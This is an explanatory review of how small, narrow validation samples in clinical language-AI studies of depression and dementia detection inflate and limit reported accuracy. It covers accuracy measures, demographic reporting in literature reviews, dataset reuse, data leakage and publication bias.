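# Small and Demographically Narrow Validation Samples in Clinical Language-AI Studies

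## What is a validation sample, and what is it supposed to show?

Clinical language AI is software that works from what people say or write about their health. Some of it infers a condition, such as depression or dementia, and some delivers care through conversation. A clinical language model takes in speech or text and returns a clinical judgement, a score or a reply. It may be a large language model (LLM), like the one behind ChatGPT, or an older text classifier, which sorts texts into fixed categories.

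Before a clinic relies on such a model, researchers have to test it on people whose condition they already know, or think they know. Those people and their texts are the validation sample. The sample stands in for the target population, a larger group who took no part in the test but on whom the model is meant to be used. How well it does so depends on how many people it includes and how closely they resemble the target population. In clinical language AI, the sample is often a few dozen or a few hundred people, and they are often students, volunteers or users of a single website or app.

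The field is no longer small. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (2025), Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues found 123 eligible studies on depression alone, with a pooled accuracy of 0.80.

### What the studies look like

Many researchers ask a model to infer a diagnosis or a questionnaire score from text. In *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs 428 diary entries by 91 users of an emotional-diary app. They recruited the users from internet communities as beta testers, for a reward of about $22. Only about a third disclosed their sex or age, and most of those who did were women and between 20 and 39.

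Other samples are much larger. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) estimated depression scores for 3,953 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the researchers' employer, from each user's first week of chat. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used sentences that 1,064 psychiatric patients had completed in a psychological test.

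An LLM can also replace a trained rater, reading an interview and scoring the person's symptoms. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 models with different instructions and scoring rules to make 880 such raters, and had each score the same 189 interviews.

Some systems are chatbots that talk to the patient. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 132 adults in two countries try a chatbot that takes people through a depression questionnaire. Other chatbots treat or advise patients. Researchers usually test these by comparing how symptoms change in people who have the chatbot and people who do not, so the trial's participants serve as the validation sample. They can be a small fraction of the patients the service sees. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational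 Agent* (2026) describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy in London. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625, obtained consent from 99 and randomised 76, then lost 30 of those to follow-up.

### An invented study, and how to measure a model

The measures are easier to follow on a worked case. The following study is invented.

Researchers test a depression screening model on 100 volunteers at one university, 78 women and 22 men, all aged 18 to 24. Each volunteer provides a writing sample for the model and fills in a depression questionnaire. Twenty volunteers, 16 women and four men, score above the questionnaire's cut-off. The model flags 16 of these 20, including all four men, and correctly leaves 72 of the other 80 unflagged.

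| Invented study | Above the cut-off | Not above the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model clears | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The questionnaire is the reference standard here, meaning that the researchers treat its results as the truth. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reports on the accuracy of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition. It reserves the term "gold standard" for a method without error.

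The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that many of these studies use, has nine questions about the person's own symptoms. Each is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and the usual screening cut-off is 10. A high score is a reason to look further but is not a diagnosis. Some people also fill in the form carelessly. When Tieleman's team had an LLM check 750 chat transcripts against the users' questionnaires, it found direct contradictions in 10.1% of cases.

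The reference standard can also be based on the same text the model is given. When Shin and colleagues had no questionnaire score for a diary, a psychiatrist read it and classed it as depressive if it contained a phrase such as "I am depressed". For those diaries, the psychiatrist and the model used the same words, which presumably makes agreement more likely.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. In the invented study, that is 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, which here is 72 of 80, or 90%. Neither figure means much alone, since a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

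Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. In the diary study, 355 of the 428 entries were not depressive, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would have been right 83% of the time. The most accurate version that Shin and colleagues tested was right 90% of the time but missed more than a third of the depressive entries.

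Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or c statistic) measures performance without a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. The invented study has 20 people above the cut-off and 80 others, so there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of those pairs that the model puts in the right order, with a tie counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

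Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% risk of depression for each of 100 people, about 30 of them should have it. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of people's scores, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

LLM raters predict a questionnaire score instead of a risk, but they can be wrong in the same way. Lin found that two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had similar AUCs (0.81 and 0.80) but flagged very different numbers of people. Among 100 people like those in the study, about 30 would be above the questionnaire cut-off. Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. A clinic that compared only the AUCs would not see this difference.

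### Internal and external validation

A model tends to do better on the people used to build it than on anyone else because it overfits, meaning it picks up chance patterns in that group along with patterns that hold generally. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model for predicting muscle injuries in elite footballers. Its AUC was 0.64 on the players used to build it, and 0.59 after the developers corrected for overfitting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) warns that performance often drops a lot in new people, even when they come from the same population.

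Researchers need to test a model on people whose data were not used to build it. In internal validation, these people come from the same source as those used to build the model. Tieleman's team did this by setting aside 422 of their Ash users and testing the finished model on them. External validation uses people from a different place, time or population. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that external validation shows whether the result can be reproduced if the new people closely resemble the old ones, and whether the model can be carried over to another population or setting if they differ.

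Sperrin and colleagues argue that external validation is not always the better kind, because the value of a test depends on how well the sample matches the target population. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester hospitals. That evidence is close to what a Manchester hospital needs, but a London hospital would need a new test on its own patients. A further test in Australia and New Zealand was external, but it offers little evidence about use in Britain. A model can therefore be "valid for" only the populations in which someone has tested it. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) put the point more strongly in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, writing that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model."

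The word "validation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, it often means tuning a model's settings before the final test. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020), a survey of papers on deep learning for medical imaging, found that 58.7% of them used the word only for tuning. The Ash study also uses the word in the machine-learning sense. Its "validation" set of 420 users guided the training, and its "test" set had 422 users. In the medical sense, the test set is the validation sample.

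### Small is one problem, narrow is another

A small sample makes an estimate uncertain. If the hypothetical researchers had recruited a different 100 students from the same university, the model might have caught 14 or 18 of 20 by chance alone.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much validation results can vary by chance. They simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, and set up the simulation so that the model's predicted risks were exactly right. The model still often looked wrong. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

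Including more people reduces sampling error, even if they are all of the same kind. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people used to calculate the figure, so quadrupling that number halves the error. Researchers report the remaining uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at that level.

A narrow sample is one whose members are more alike in age, education, ethnicity, language, setting or severity of illness than the target population. It can make the estimate systematically wrong for people unlike those sampled. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties" but vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. They can also vary with how patients use language. A student of 19 and a retired man of 70 may well describe low mood in different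 words, and the older man may not describe it at all.

The two errors add up in a simple way:

*estimate − truth for the target population = (estimate − truth for people like those sampled) + (truth for people like those sampled − truth for the target population)*

Recruiting more people of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce the difference in accuracy between the population sampled and the population where the tool will be used. Suppose a screener detects 80% of depressed students at a university and 60% of depressed adults at a general practice. Testing it on 10,000 of those students would give a figure very close to 80%, which would still be about 20 points too high for the practice. The confidence interval would not reflect this gap, because it accounts only for sampling error.

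The Ash study's sample is fairly large but narrow. Everyone in it used the same app and had filled in the questionnaire, and 81.8% scored 10 or more. Only 29 of the 422 test users had minimal symptoms. The model placed one of those 29 in the right severity band and rated the rest too high, which Tieleman and colleagues attribute to training on a mostly severe group. A sample ten times larger with the same mix would give a more precise estimate of that error, but it would not show how well the model works for people who never downloaded the app. The researchers call for tests on other platforms and populations before anyone uses the model to screen a population.

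Whether a sample is too narrow depends on its purpose. If the invented university wants a screener only for its own students aged 18 to 24, the age range is not a problem, though the volunteers might still differ from students who ignored the invitation. Students are a legitimate population to study. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, reviewed chatbots for university students alone, partly because earlier reviews had often mixed age groups. A narrow sample may also do no harm if the model happens to work equally well on everyone, but a sample without older people or patients can't show whether it does.

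### "Detects depression with 80% sensitivity"

The authors of the invented study might well put that sentence in their abstract. The arithmetic behind it is correct. Here is what it leaves out, much of which Bossuyt and colleagues ask every accuracy study to report:

- "Depression" means a score above a cut-off on a questionnaire. No clinician diagnosed anyone, and the sentence names neither the questionnaire nor the cut-off.
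- The 80% rests on 20 people. The other 80 volunteers contribute nothing to it, and there is no confidence interval.
- The model also flagged eight people who were not above the cut-off. Without the specificity, a reader cannot tell this model from one that flags nearly everyone.
- All the participants were volunteers, from one university, and between 18 and 24 years old.
- Most were women. The model detected 12 of the 16 women above the cut-off and all four of the men, and four men are far too few to show that it works better for men.
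- The 20 may have scored just above the cut-off or been severely ill. Some of the other 80 may have had anxiety or another condition that is easily confused with depression, or all of them may have been well.
- One in five volunteers was above the cut-off. Where depression is rarer or more common, the same flag means something different.
- The researchers may have fixed the model's threshold in advance, or picked it after seeing which one gave the best result.
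- The people used to build the model may have come from the same university, which would make this an internal validation.
- The sentence has no target population. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, want authors to name it in the title of the paper. A screener for students who walk into a campus counselling service and a screener for all adults registered with a general practice are different proposals, and 100 student volunteers are much better evidence for the first.

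## Who has been studied so far, and how often do papers say so?

Most papers on predicting mental health from text do not describe who was in the validation sample, and many omit even the number of people studied. Readers need to know who was in the sample to judge whether a result applies to older patients or to men.

The most detailed count comes from Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*. In January 2025 they searched five databases for English-language research articles, published from 2019 to 2024, that used an LLM to judge whether someone had a mental health condition or how severe it was. They required articles to use real text and excluded preprints and anything not openly available. They counted BERT, a text model from 2018, as an LLM, and 124 of the 201 included articles used it.

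Of those 201 articles, 122 (60.7%) did not give the number of participants. Only 43 (21.4%) gave any demographic information. Age appeared in 35 (17.4%), sex or gender in 32 (15.9%), race, ethnicity or cultural background in 11 (5.5%), and education or academic status in nine (4.5%).

Far more of the articles, 172 (85.6%), gave the number of documents, such as posts, clinical notes or transcripts, which can be much larger than the number of people. The diary study by Shin and colleagues had almost five entries per writer. One person's entries tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of entries from different people. Readers can't tell how much less from the document count alone.

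Two thirds of the articles (133) used posts from social media or online forums, most often Reddit or Twitter. Another 62 used text from clinical or semi-clinical settings, such as interviews and therapy transcripts, and 10 used electronic health records. Three quarters (153) used English text, but 75 of those did not state the language, so the reviewers had to infer it from the models or datasets. Nearly three quarters (148) were about depression. The typical person studied is therefore an English-speaking social media user of unknown age and sex whom the researchers classified as depressed or not depressed.

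Some articles lack demographics because they used social media data, and platforms rarely attach a user's age to a post. But 68 articles used no social media, and only 43 articles in total reported demographics, so at least 25 of the 68 reported none.

Some researchers don't report demographics even though they are aware of representation bias, a mismatch between the people in the data and the target population. Bleuze's team found 52 articles that mentioned this bias, more than the number that reported any demographics, so at least nine mentioned it without describing their own participants.

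These figures have two limitations. One person extracted the data from all 201 articles. Authors who reuse a dataset may also leave the description of its participants to the original publication, where a reader could find it with some effort.

### A larger count with softer numbers

In *Natural Language Processing and Social Determinants of Health in Mental Health Research*, Scherbakov and colleagues (2025) reviewed a much broader set of studies. They searched three databases in September 2024 for studies that applied any automated text analysis to any area of mental health. They excluded reviews, conference papers, book chapters and papers whose full text their software could not retrieve, which left 1,768 studies. Age appeared in 56.2% of them and gender in 48.8%, about three times the rates that Bleuze and colleagues found.

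The review's abstract and body give different counts. The abstract gives 877 studies (56.5%) for age and 760 (49%) for gender, which implies a total of about 1,552, but it also gives the number of included studies as 1,768. The counts in the body, 993 and 863, match that total. The percentages hardly change, but the counts are better quoted from the body.

A bigger problem is that an LLM read the papers and extracted the data. When a human reviewer checked its work on 30 publications, its precision for demographic variables was only 0.66, so about a third of the variables it listed were wrong. Most often, the LLM had listed age or gender because a paper mentioned it in the introduction, even though the analysis didn't use it. If that error rate held for both age and gender, the true figures would be nearer 37% and 32%. This correction is rough, because the sample was small and the reviewer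 did not look for variables the LLM had missed.

Even 37% is about double the 17.4% in the smaller review. The most likely reason is that the two teams reviewed different literatures. Clinical data were the main source in 42.4% of the studies Scherbakov's team reviewed, and patient records usually include age and sex. Bleuze's team found 61.7% of their articles in IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, and few of them used health records. The two reviews are closer on other characteristics. Scherbakov's team found race reported in 9.7% of studies and education in 2.7%, before any correction for false positives.

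### Studies with no patients in them

Some studies have no participants to describe. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026) reviews 41 articles on diagnosis, prognosis and decision support. In 13 of them (31.7%), researchers had checked the model against clinicians' assessments using real patient data. The reviewers accepted articles published between January 2021 and October 2025, though the starting date in their abstract is January 2023. They excluded studies that used synthetic data and kept only journals in the top quarter of their university's ranking, which removed 1,601 papers.

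Ten of the others used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of imaginary or composite cases, and six used medical examination questions. Because a vignette about a 70-year-old woman is not written by one, it gives little evidence about how the model handles the way such patients speak.

Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found an even higher share of invented cases. They looked for studies published from November 2022 that tested general-purpose LLMs, without extra training, on mental health care tasks. They last updated their search in March 2026. Of the 66 studies they included, 37 used vignettes or simulations, 22 used existing data and seven collected data during the study. When they rated the quality of 48 non-randomised quantitative studies, they judged that six had unrepresentative samples and could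 not tell for another 15.

Patients are scarce in studies of treatment too. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher, Egger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed papers on LLMs in mental health care, from a search up to April 2025. Only four measured effects on people, and only two of those included diagnosed patients. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of LLM counselling chatbots, from a search covering January 2020 to May 2025. None reported a registered randomised trial or an independent clinical validation in real-world care. The review excluded chatbots that follow a fixed script, so it does not cover the older trials of those.

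### Why trials report more

Researchers who run trials describe their participants much more often. *Common practices for sociodemographic data reporting in digital mental health intervention research* (Kirvin-Quamme, Kissinger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 299 randomised trials of mental health apps published from 2007 to 2022. Most of the reviewers worked for Woebot Health, which makes a mental health chatbot. The trials covered many kinds of app, so they only partly overlap with research on clinical language AI.

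| Share of studies reporting | Bleuze and colleagues: prediction with LLMs | Scherbakov and colleagues: any text analysis | Kirvin-Quamme and colleagues: app trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 201 | 1,768 | 299 |
| Age | 17.4% | 56.2% (probably too high) | 97% |
| Sex or gender | 15.9% | 48.8% (gender only; probably too high) | 98% |
| Race or ethnicity | 5.5% | 9.7% (race only) | 48% |
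| Education | 4.5% | 2.7% | 67% |

Part of the explanation is presumably practical. People running a trial have to recruit each participant and ask some questions before treatment starts, so adding age and education to the form takes little extra effort. A team building a prediction model often downloads text that people wrote for other reasons. As Scherbakov and colleagues point out, social media data rarely include age or region, and health records do not routinely include social information.

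Trial researchers also need demographic information for their own analysis. They have to include a table of participants to show that the people who got the app resembled the people who did not. Prediction studies make no such comparison, so researchers can train a model, calculate its accuracy and publish the result without knowing who wrote the texts.

Professional habits may matter as well. Only 76 of the 201 articles that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed had an author with a medical affiliation, and articles without one used social media significantly more often. The reviewers did not report whether medical authors described participants better, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

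Trials often omit demographic information too, though. Kirvin-Quamme and colleagues checked for 16 sociodemographic domains and found that trials reported 4.64 on average and never more than nine. Disability status and sexual orientation each appeared in 2% of trials. Some authors gave only the percentage of women, and others listed only the majority groups. *Universal digital mental health interventions for children and youth*, a review of programmes open to all young people, found that 63% of studies did not report race or ethnicity.

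To show whether something works for each group, a study must also analyse its results by group, not just describe its participants. *Dealing with Diversity in Digital Psychological Interventions for Young People* reviewed 25 papers. All 25 gave the participants' gender, but only nine analysed results by gender. Fifteen gave ethnicity, and four analysed results by it. Among the 201 prediction articles, Bleuze and colleagues found only five that discussed fairness between groups, and only some of those published results by group.

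### The same few people, many times over

Counting papers also overstates how many people researchers have studied, because many teams use the same datasets. Two of the most popular are DAIC and eRisk.

The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) contains 621 interviews recorded to support the diagnosis of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Bleuze and colleagues, the interviewees were veterans of the US armed forces and volunteers who answered online advertisements in California. Many researchers use one part of the corpus, DAIC-WOZ, in which people talk to "Ellie", an animated interviewer controlled by a researcher in another room (WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz"). The reference standard for depression is the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about thoughts of death or self-harm.

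DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) gives the standard split as 107 for training, 35 for tuning and 47 for testing. The training set has 63 men and 44 women, and 31 of the 107 count as depressed, 17 of them women and 14 men. A model trained on this set alone therefore learns how depressed men talk from only 14 examples. Some of these men may be veterans, and all of them were talking to an animated character.

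Researchers have been using these interviews for years. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) cites five papers from 2021 to 2023 as examples of their use in depression detection. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) uses them again and acknowledges that the dataset is small and noisy. The researchers dropped ten sessions with known data faults, presented their work as a controlled comparison of methods, and did not claim that the model was ready for clinics.

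Suppose 50 teams each test a model on the 47 test interviews. If those 47 people happen to be easier to classify than most, all 50 results will be too high, and their agreement will not reveal the error. A reviewer who pooled the results as if they came from 50 separate samples would get a confidence interval that was much too narrow. Repeated use also favours methods that happen to suit these interviews, since researchers tend to build on whatever scored well before.

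Leung and colleagues excluded duplicate reports but kept studies that shared a dataset if they tested different LLMs or looked at different outcomes. That makes sense for comparing models, but it means their 66 studies may not represent 66 separate sets of people or cases.

Reusing datasets is useful because when two models score the same interviews, differences between the people interviewed can't explain why one did better. Sharing data also lets outsiders check a result, which is why Scherbakov and colleagues want more of it. By their count, 20.5% of studies used publicly available data and another 14.9% used data available under certain conditions. But a shared dataset is much better for ranking methods than for estimating how well any of them would work on patients.

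The eRisk datasets come from shared tasks, held at the CLEF conference since 2017, in which teams try their methods on the same data. Bleuze and colleagues describe two of the depression datasets. The first began with about 531,000 posts by 892 Reddit users. The organisers classed as depressed the 137 users who had clearly stated that they had a diagnosis. "I was diagnosed with depression" counted, but "I think I have depression" did not. The 755 controls were random users, plus some who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis.

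This selects for people who have received a diagnosis and chosen to write about it in public. Someone who has undiagnosed depression or keeps a diagnosis private could easily be among the controls. The organisers added more users in later years, but a larger dataset built by the same rule would still have this problem.

For the second dataset, Reddit users filled in a questionnaire derived from the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard self-report measure, and the organisers collected their entire posting histories. This is a better reference standard, but the sample was much smaller, with 20 people in 2019 and up to 90 by 2021. As with most social media data, readers generally aren't told the users' ages, sexes or ethnicities.

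### How many of them are students?

No review of clinical language models seems to have counted how many studies used student samples, and it would be difficult to do from the published papers. Bleuze and colleagues found that only nine of 201 articles reported education or academic status. For the other 192, a reviewer would have to guess from the recruitment method, if the article described it. The review by Shao and colleagues can't be used to calculate the share of studies with student samples either, because it covered only students.

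The closest figures come from *Self-Administered Interventions Based on Natural Language Processing Models*, a review of 21 studies of self-help programs that process language. Seven of the 21 (33%) included university students, and seven focused on people with mental disorders, some of whom had only screened positive. Women were the majority in 19 studies, including three that had no men. Of the 20 studies that gave a mean age, half had samples aged 18 to 29.

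Students are more prominent in research that tries to detect stress, anxiety and mild depression from phones and wearable sensors. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression* found 28 studies of students, significantly more than of employees or adults in general, with an average of 137 participants. Those studies use sensor data, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for studies of language models. Language-model studies may rely on students just as heavily, or less, since many teams get their text from Reddit, where a user's occupation is usually unknown.

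## What does a small sample do to a reported accuracy?

A small sample makes a reported accuracy imprecise. It also tends to make it too high, because researchers choose which version of a model to report, and journals choose which papers to publish, after seeing the results. A reader can calculate the imprecision from a few numbers in the paper, but the upward bias is harder to detect in a single study.

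### How uncertain is 16 out of 20?

In the invented study, the model detected 16 of the 20 volunteers above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 80%. The Wilson interval is a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, and it behaves reasonably well in small samples. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* people, its two ends are

*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96.

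For the sensitivity, 16 of 20, this gives an interval of 58% to 92%, so the model might miss as many as two in five depressed students or as few as one in twelve. For the specificity, 72 of 80, the interval is 81% to 95%. It is much narrower because it is based on four times as many people.

For sensitivity, *n* counts only the people who have the condition. If the researchers recruited another 900 students, none of them depressed, they could report a sample of 1,000, but the interval for sensitivity would still be 58% to 92%. If they had instead tested 100 volunteers, 50 of them depressed, and detected 40, the interval would be 67% to 89%. An interval 10 percentage points wide would require about 245 depressed people, which means recruiting about 1,225 volunteers if one in five is depressed.

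Twenty cases is a realistic number. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 172 studies of depression screening tools. The median study had 194 participants, but only about 20 had depression.

### The same calculation for the AUC

For the AUC, Riley and colleagues use a formula by Newcombe, which makes no assumption about how the model's scores are distributed. It gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If *C* is the AUC, *N* the number of people and *φ* the share who have the condition, then

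*SE(C) = √{ C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − C)/(2 − C) + (N/2 − 1)C/(1 + C)] / [N²φ(1 − φ)] }*

The last term, *N²φ(1 − φ)*, is the number of people with the condition multiplied by the number without it. In the invented study, this product is 1,600, the number of pairs used to calculate the AUC. If the model's AUC is 0.80, the standard error is 0.056 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.91.

Riley's group recommends a sample large enough for an interval no wider than 0.1. Their software finds the right size by trying one number after another, because they believed that nobody could rearrange the formula to give *N* directly. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, showed that it can be done. They are plant pathologists, and they used algebra software and several LLMs, some of which gave wrong answers. The version they recommend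 is short enough for a pocket calculator:

*N = [Aδ + √(A²δ² + 16A(1 − δ))] / 4*

Here *A* = *C*(1 − *C*)/[*SE*²*φ*(1 − *φ*)] and *δ* = (1 − *C*)/(2 − *C*) + *C*/(1 + *C*). The table shows the result for an interval 0.1 wide. The 20% row is for the invented study, and the others are for examples that Shah and colleagues took from earlier work by Riley's group.

| Expected AUC | Share with the condition | People needed | Of whom have the condition |
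|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 302 | 151 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 471 | 94 |
| 0.70 | 10% | 1,154 | 115 |
| 0.80 | 1.8% | 4,252 | 77 |

The total number of people required rises steeply as the condition gets rarer, while the required number of cases changes much less. The calculation also depends on a guess at the AUC. In the 1.8% example, the study would need 5,125 people if the true AUC were 0.75 and 3,271 if it were 0.85.

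### Calibration takes more people still

A sample that is large enough to estimate the AUC may be too small to check calibration. In the simulated covid-19 studies, about 43 of the 100 patients deteriorated, twice as many as in the invented study. The calibration curves, which plot observed against predicted risk, still scattered widely. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%, although the true risk was 90%.

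Riley's group recommends calculating the sample size needed for each measure and using the largest. For the covid-19 model, 347 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC, but the calibration slope, which shows whether observed risks rise as steeply as predicted ones, needs 949. It would need more if the patients had a narrower case mix, with predicted risks closer together.

Many researchers use a simpler rule. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. It concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 events (people who have the outcome), and ideally 200 or more. Riley's group, which includes Collins, now treats such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. For the covid-19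 model, 100 events means 233 patients. In simulated studies of that size, the observed risks at most points on the curve still varied by 20 to 25 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 in studies of 949 patients.

The rule is reasonable for some purposes. The invented study would need 94 depressed volunteers to estimate its AUC, which is close to the rule's 100, but it has only 20.

Models that predict a score have the same problem. One of Riley's examples is a model that estimates pain in people with chronic back pain from brain scans and other bodily signals. It isn't a language model, but the same arithmetic would apply to an LLM that estimates a questionnaire score. Its developers tested it on 53 people and found an R² of 0.40, meaning it accounted for 40% of the variation in pain scores. The 95% interval was 0.20 to 0.60, so the true figure could be half the reported one or 50% higher.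 Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.1 would require testing the model on 886 people.

### Why small studies tend to report results that are too high

Sampling error alone is as likely to make a result too low as too high. An upward bias appears when someone keeps only the best of several results.

Suppose the invented team tries ten prompts, each of which would detect 80% of depressed students in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent and the sample had 20 depressed volunteers, there would be about an even chance that at least one prompt detects 19 or 20 of them. The team could report a sensitivity of 95% or more for a prompt that is no better than the others. In practice, the prompts would tend to miss the same people, so the effect would be smaller. With 245 depressed volunteers, it would be much smaller still.

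A small sample can also inflate accuracy when researchers use the same people to choose a cut-off and to test it. Levis and colleagues measured this effect for the PHQ-9 by pooling data on 44,503 people from 100 studies and treating them as a complete population. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people. In each sample, they picked the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and calculated its accuracy in the same people. The chosen cut-offs varied, and sensitivity came out too high, especially in the smaller samples. Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its value in the full population, probably because it is calculated from many more people.

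The paper also describes an earlier study that did this for a questionnaire on postnatal depression. In samples of 100 people, the "best" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity was 7 points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, the cut-off ranged from 8 to 13, and sensitivity was 1 point too high on average. In the review of 172 studies, 76% found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended using it in their population.

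Building a model involves many choices, such as which features of speech to measure, which algorithm to use and how to split the data. In *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which 46 research teams received the same dataset and question but produced widely different models and performance estimates. Ng, Xu and colleagues also warn that a team can overfit to a test set without ever training on it. If the team checks each new version on the same test participants and keeps the changes that improve the results, it gradually fits the model to those participants.

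In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues looked for such problems in 25 studies that tried to detect depression from voice recordings. Twenty used DAIC-WOZ, the set of 189 interviews. In 12 studies, they found data leakage (information from the test set getting into the training) or a high risk of it. Usually the same speaker was in both sets, so the model could do well by recognising the voice. When they reproduced this mistake with a simple classifier, its sensitivity rose from 0.42 to 0.60.

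Luck had a large effect too. Sha's team ran the classifier without leakage 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. Accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, with an average of 0.65. Only one of the 25 studies had used more than one seed. Readers have no way to tell whether the seeds in the other 24 were chosen because they gave high accuracy.

Sha's team also tested several kinds of model on a larger dataset of 833 people and found no reliable sign that the models could detect depression. Those models used the sound of the voice, so this result is not evidence against models that use the words people say.

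Publication adds another round of selection. If ten teams each test a model honestly on 50 people, their results will differ by chance, and the teams with the highest accuracies are the most likely to write up their results and have them accepted. The average published accuracy can therefore be too high even if no paper contains a mistake.

### Dementia detection from speech

If small studies are biased upwards, reported accuracy should fall as samples grow. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022), Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues showed this for models that use speech to distinguish people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment from healthy people. They took 77 studies from three earlier reviews and found usable figures for 59 classifiers. Accuracy fell by 0.04 for each unit increase in the logarithm of sample size.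 If the logarithm is natural, their equation gives an accuracy of about 84% for detecting Alzheimer's disease in a study of 100 people and 74% in a study of 1,000.

Larger studies tend to report lower accuracy, which is the reverse of what should happen. The sample sizes include the people used for training, and a model with more people to learn from should do better, or at least no worse. Berisha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and publication bias. They point to the same pattern in more than 200 studies that used brain scans to detect psychiatric and neurological conditions.

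Their data can't prove this explanation. Larger studies may also have recruited more varied people, or people with milder symptoms, who are harder to classify. When a paper reported several models, the team used the one with the highest accuracy, which would itself favour small studies. But readers who remember a paper by its best result would have the same bias.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025) model this explanation mathematically in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*. They assume that true accuracy rises with the number of people, *n*, along the curve *A + αn^β* towards a ceiling *A*, where *α* and *β* are both negative. They also assume that overfitting adds *ζ/√n* to the measured accuracy, that random error has a standard deviation of *c/√n*, and that teams publish only results above some threshold.

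One of their simulations shows how these parts combine. With its settings (*A* = 0.78, *α* = −1.24, *β* = −0.76, *ζ* = 0.45, *c* = 0.50), true accuracy is 72% in studies of 50 people and 77% in studies of 1,000. Overfitting adds about 6 percentage points to measured accuracy in the small studies and 1 point in the large ones. If teams publish only accuracies above 80%, the average published figure is about 85% for the small studies and 81% for the large ones. Readers of those papers would think that accuracy falls as sample size grows, when it actually rises.

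In a 2024 preprint, Saidi and colleagues then estimated the ceiling from published accuracies. They put it at 79% (95% interval 75% to 83%) for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech and 76% (71% to 86%) for other cognitive impairment. Many of the published results are above the corrected curve.

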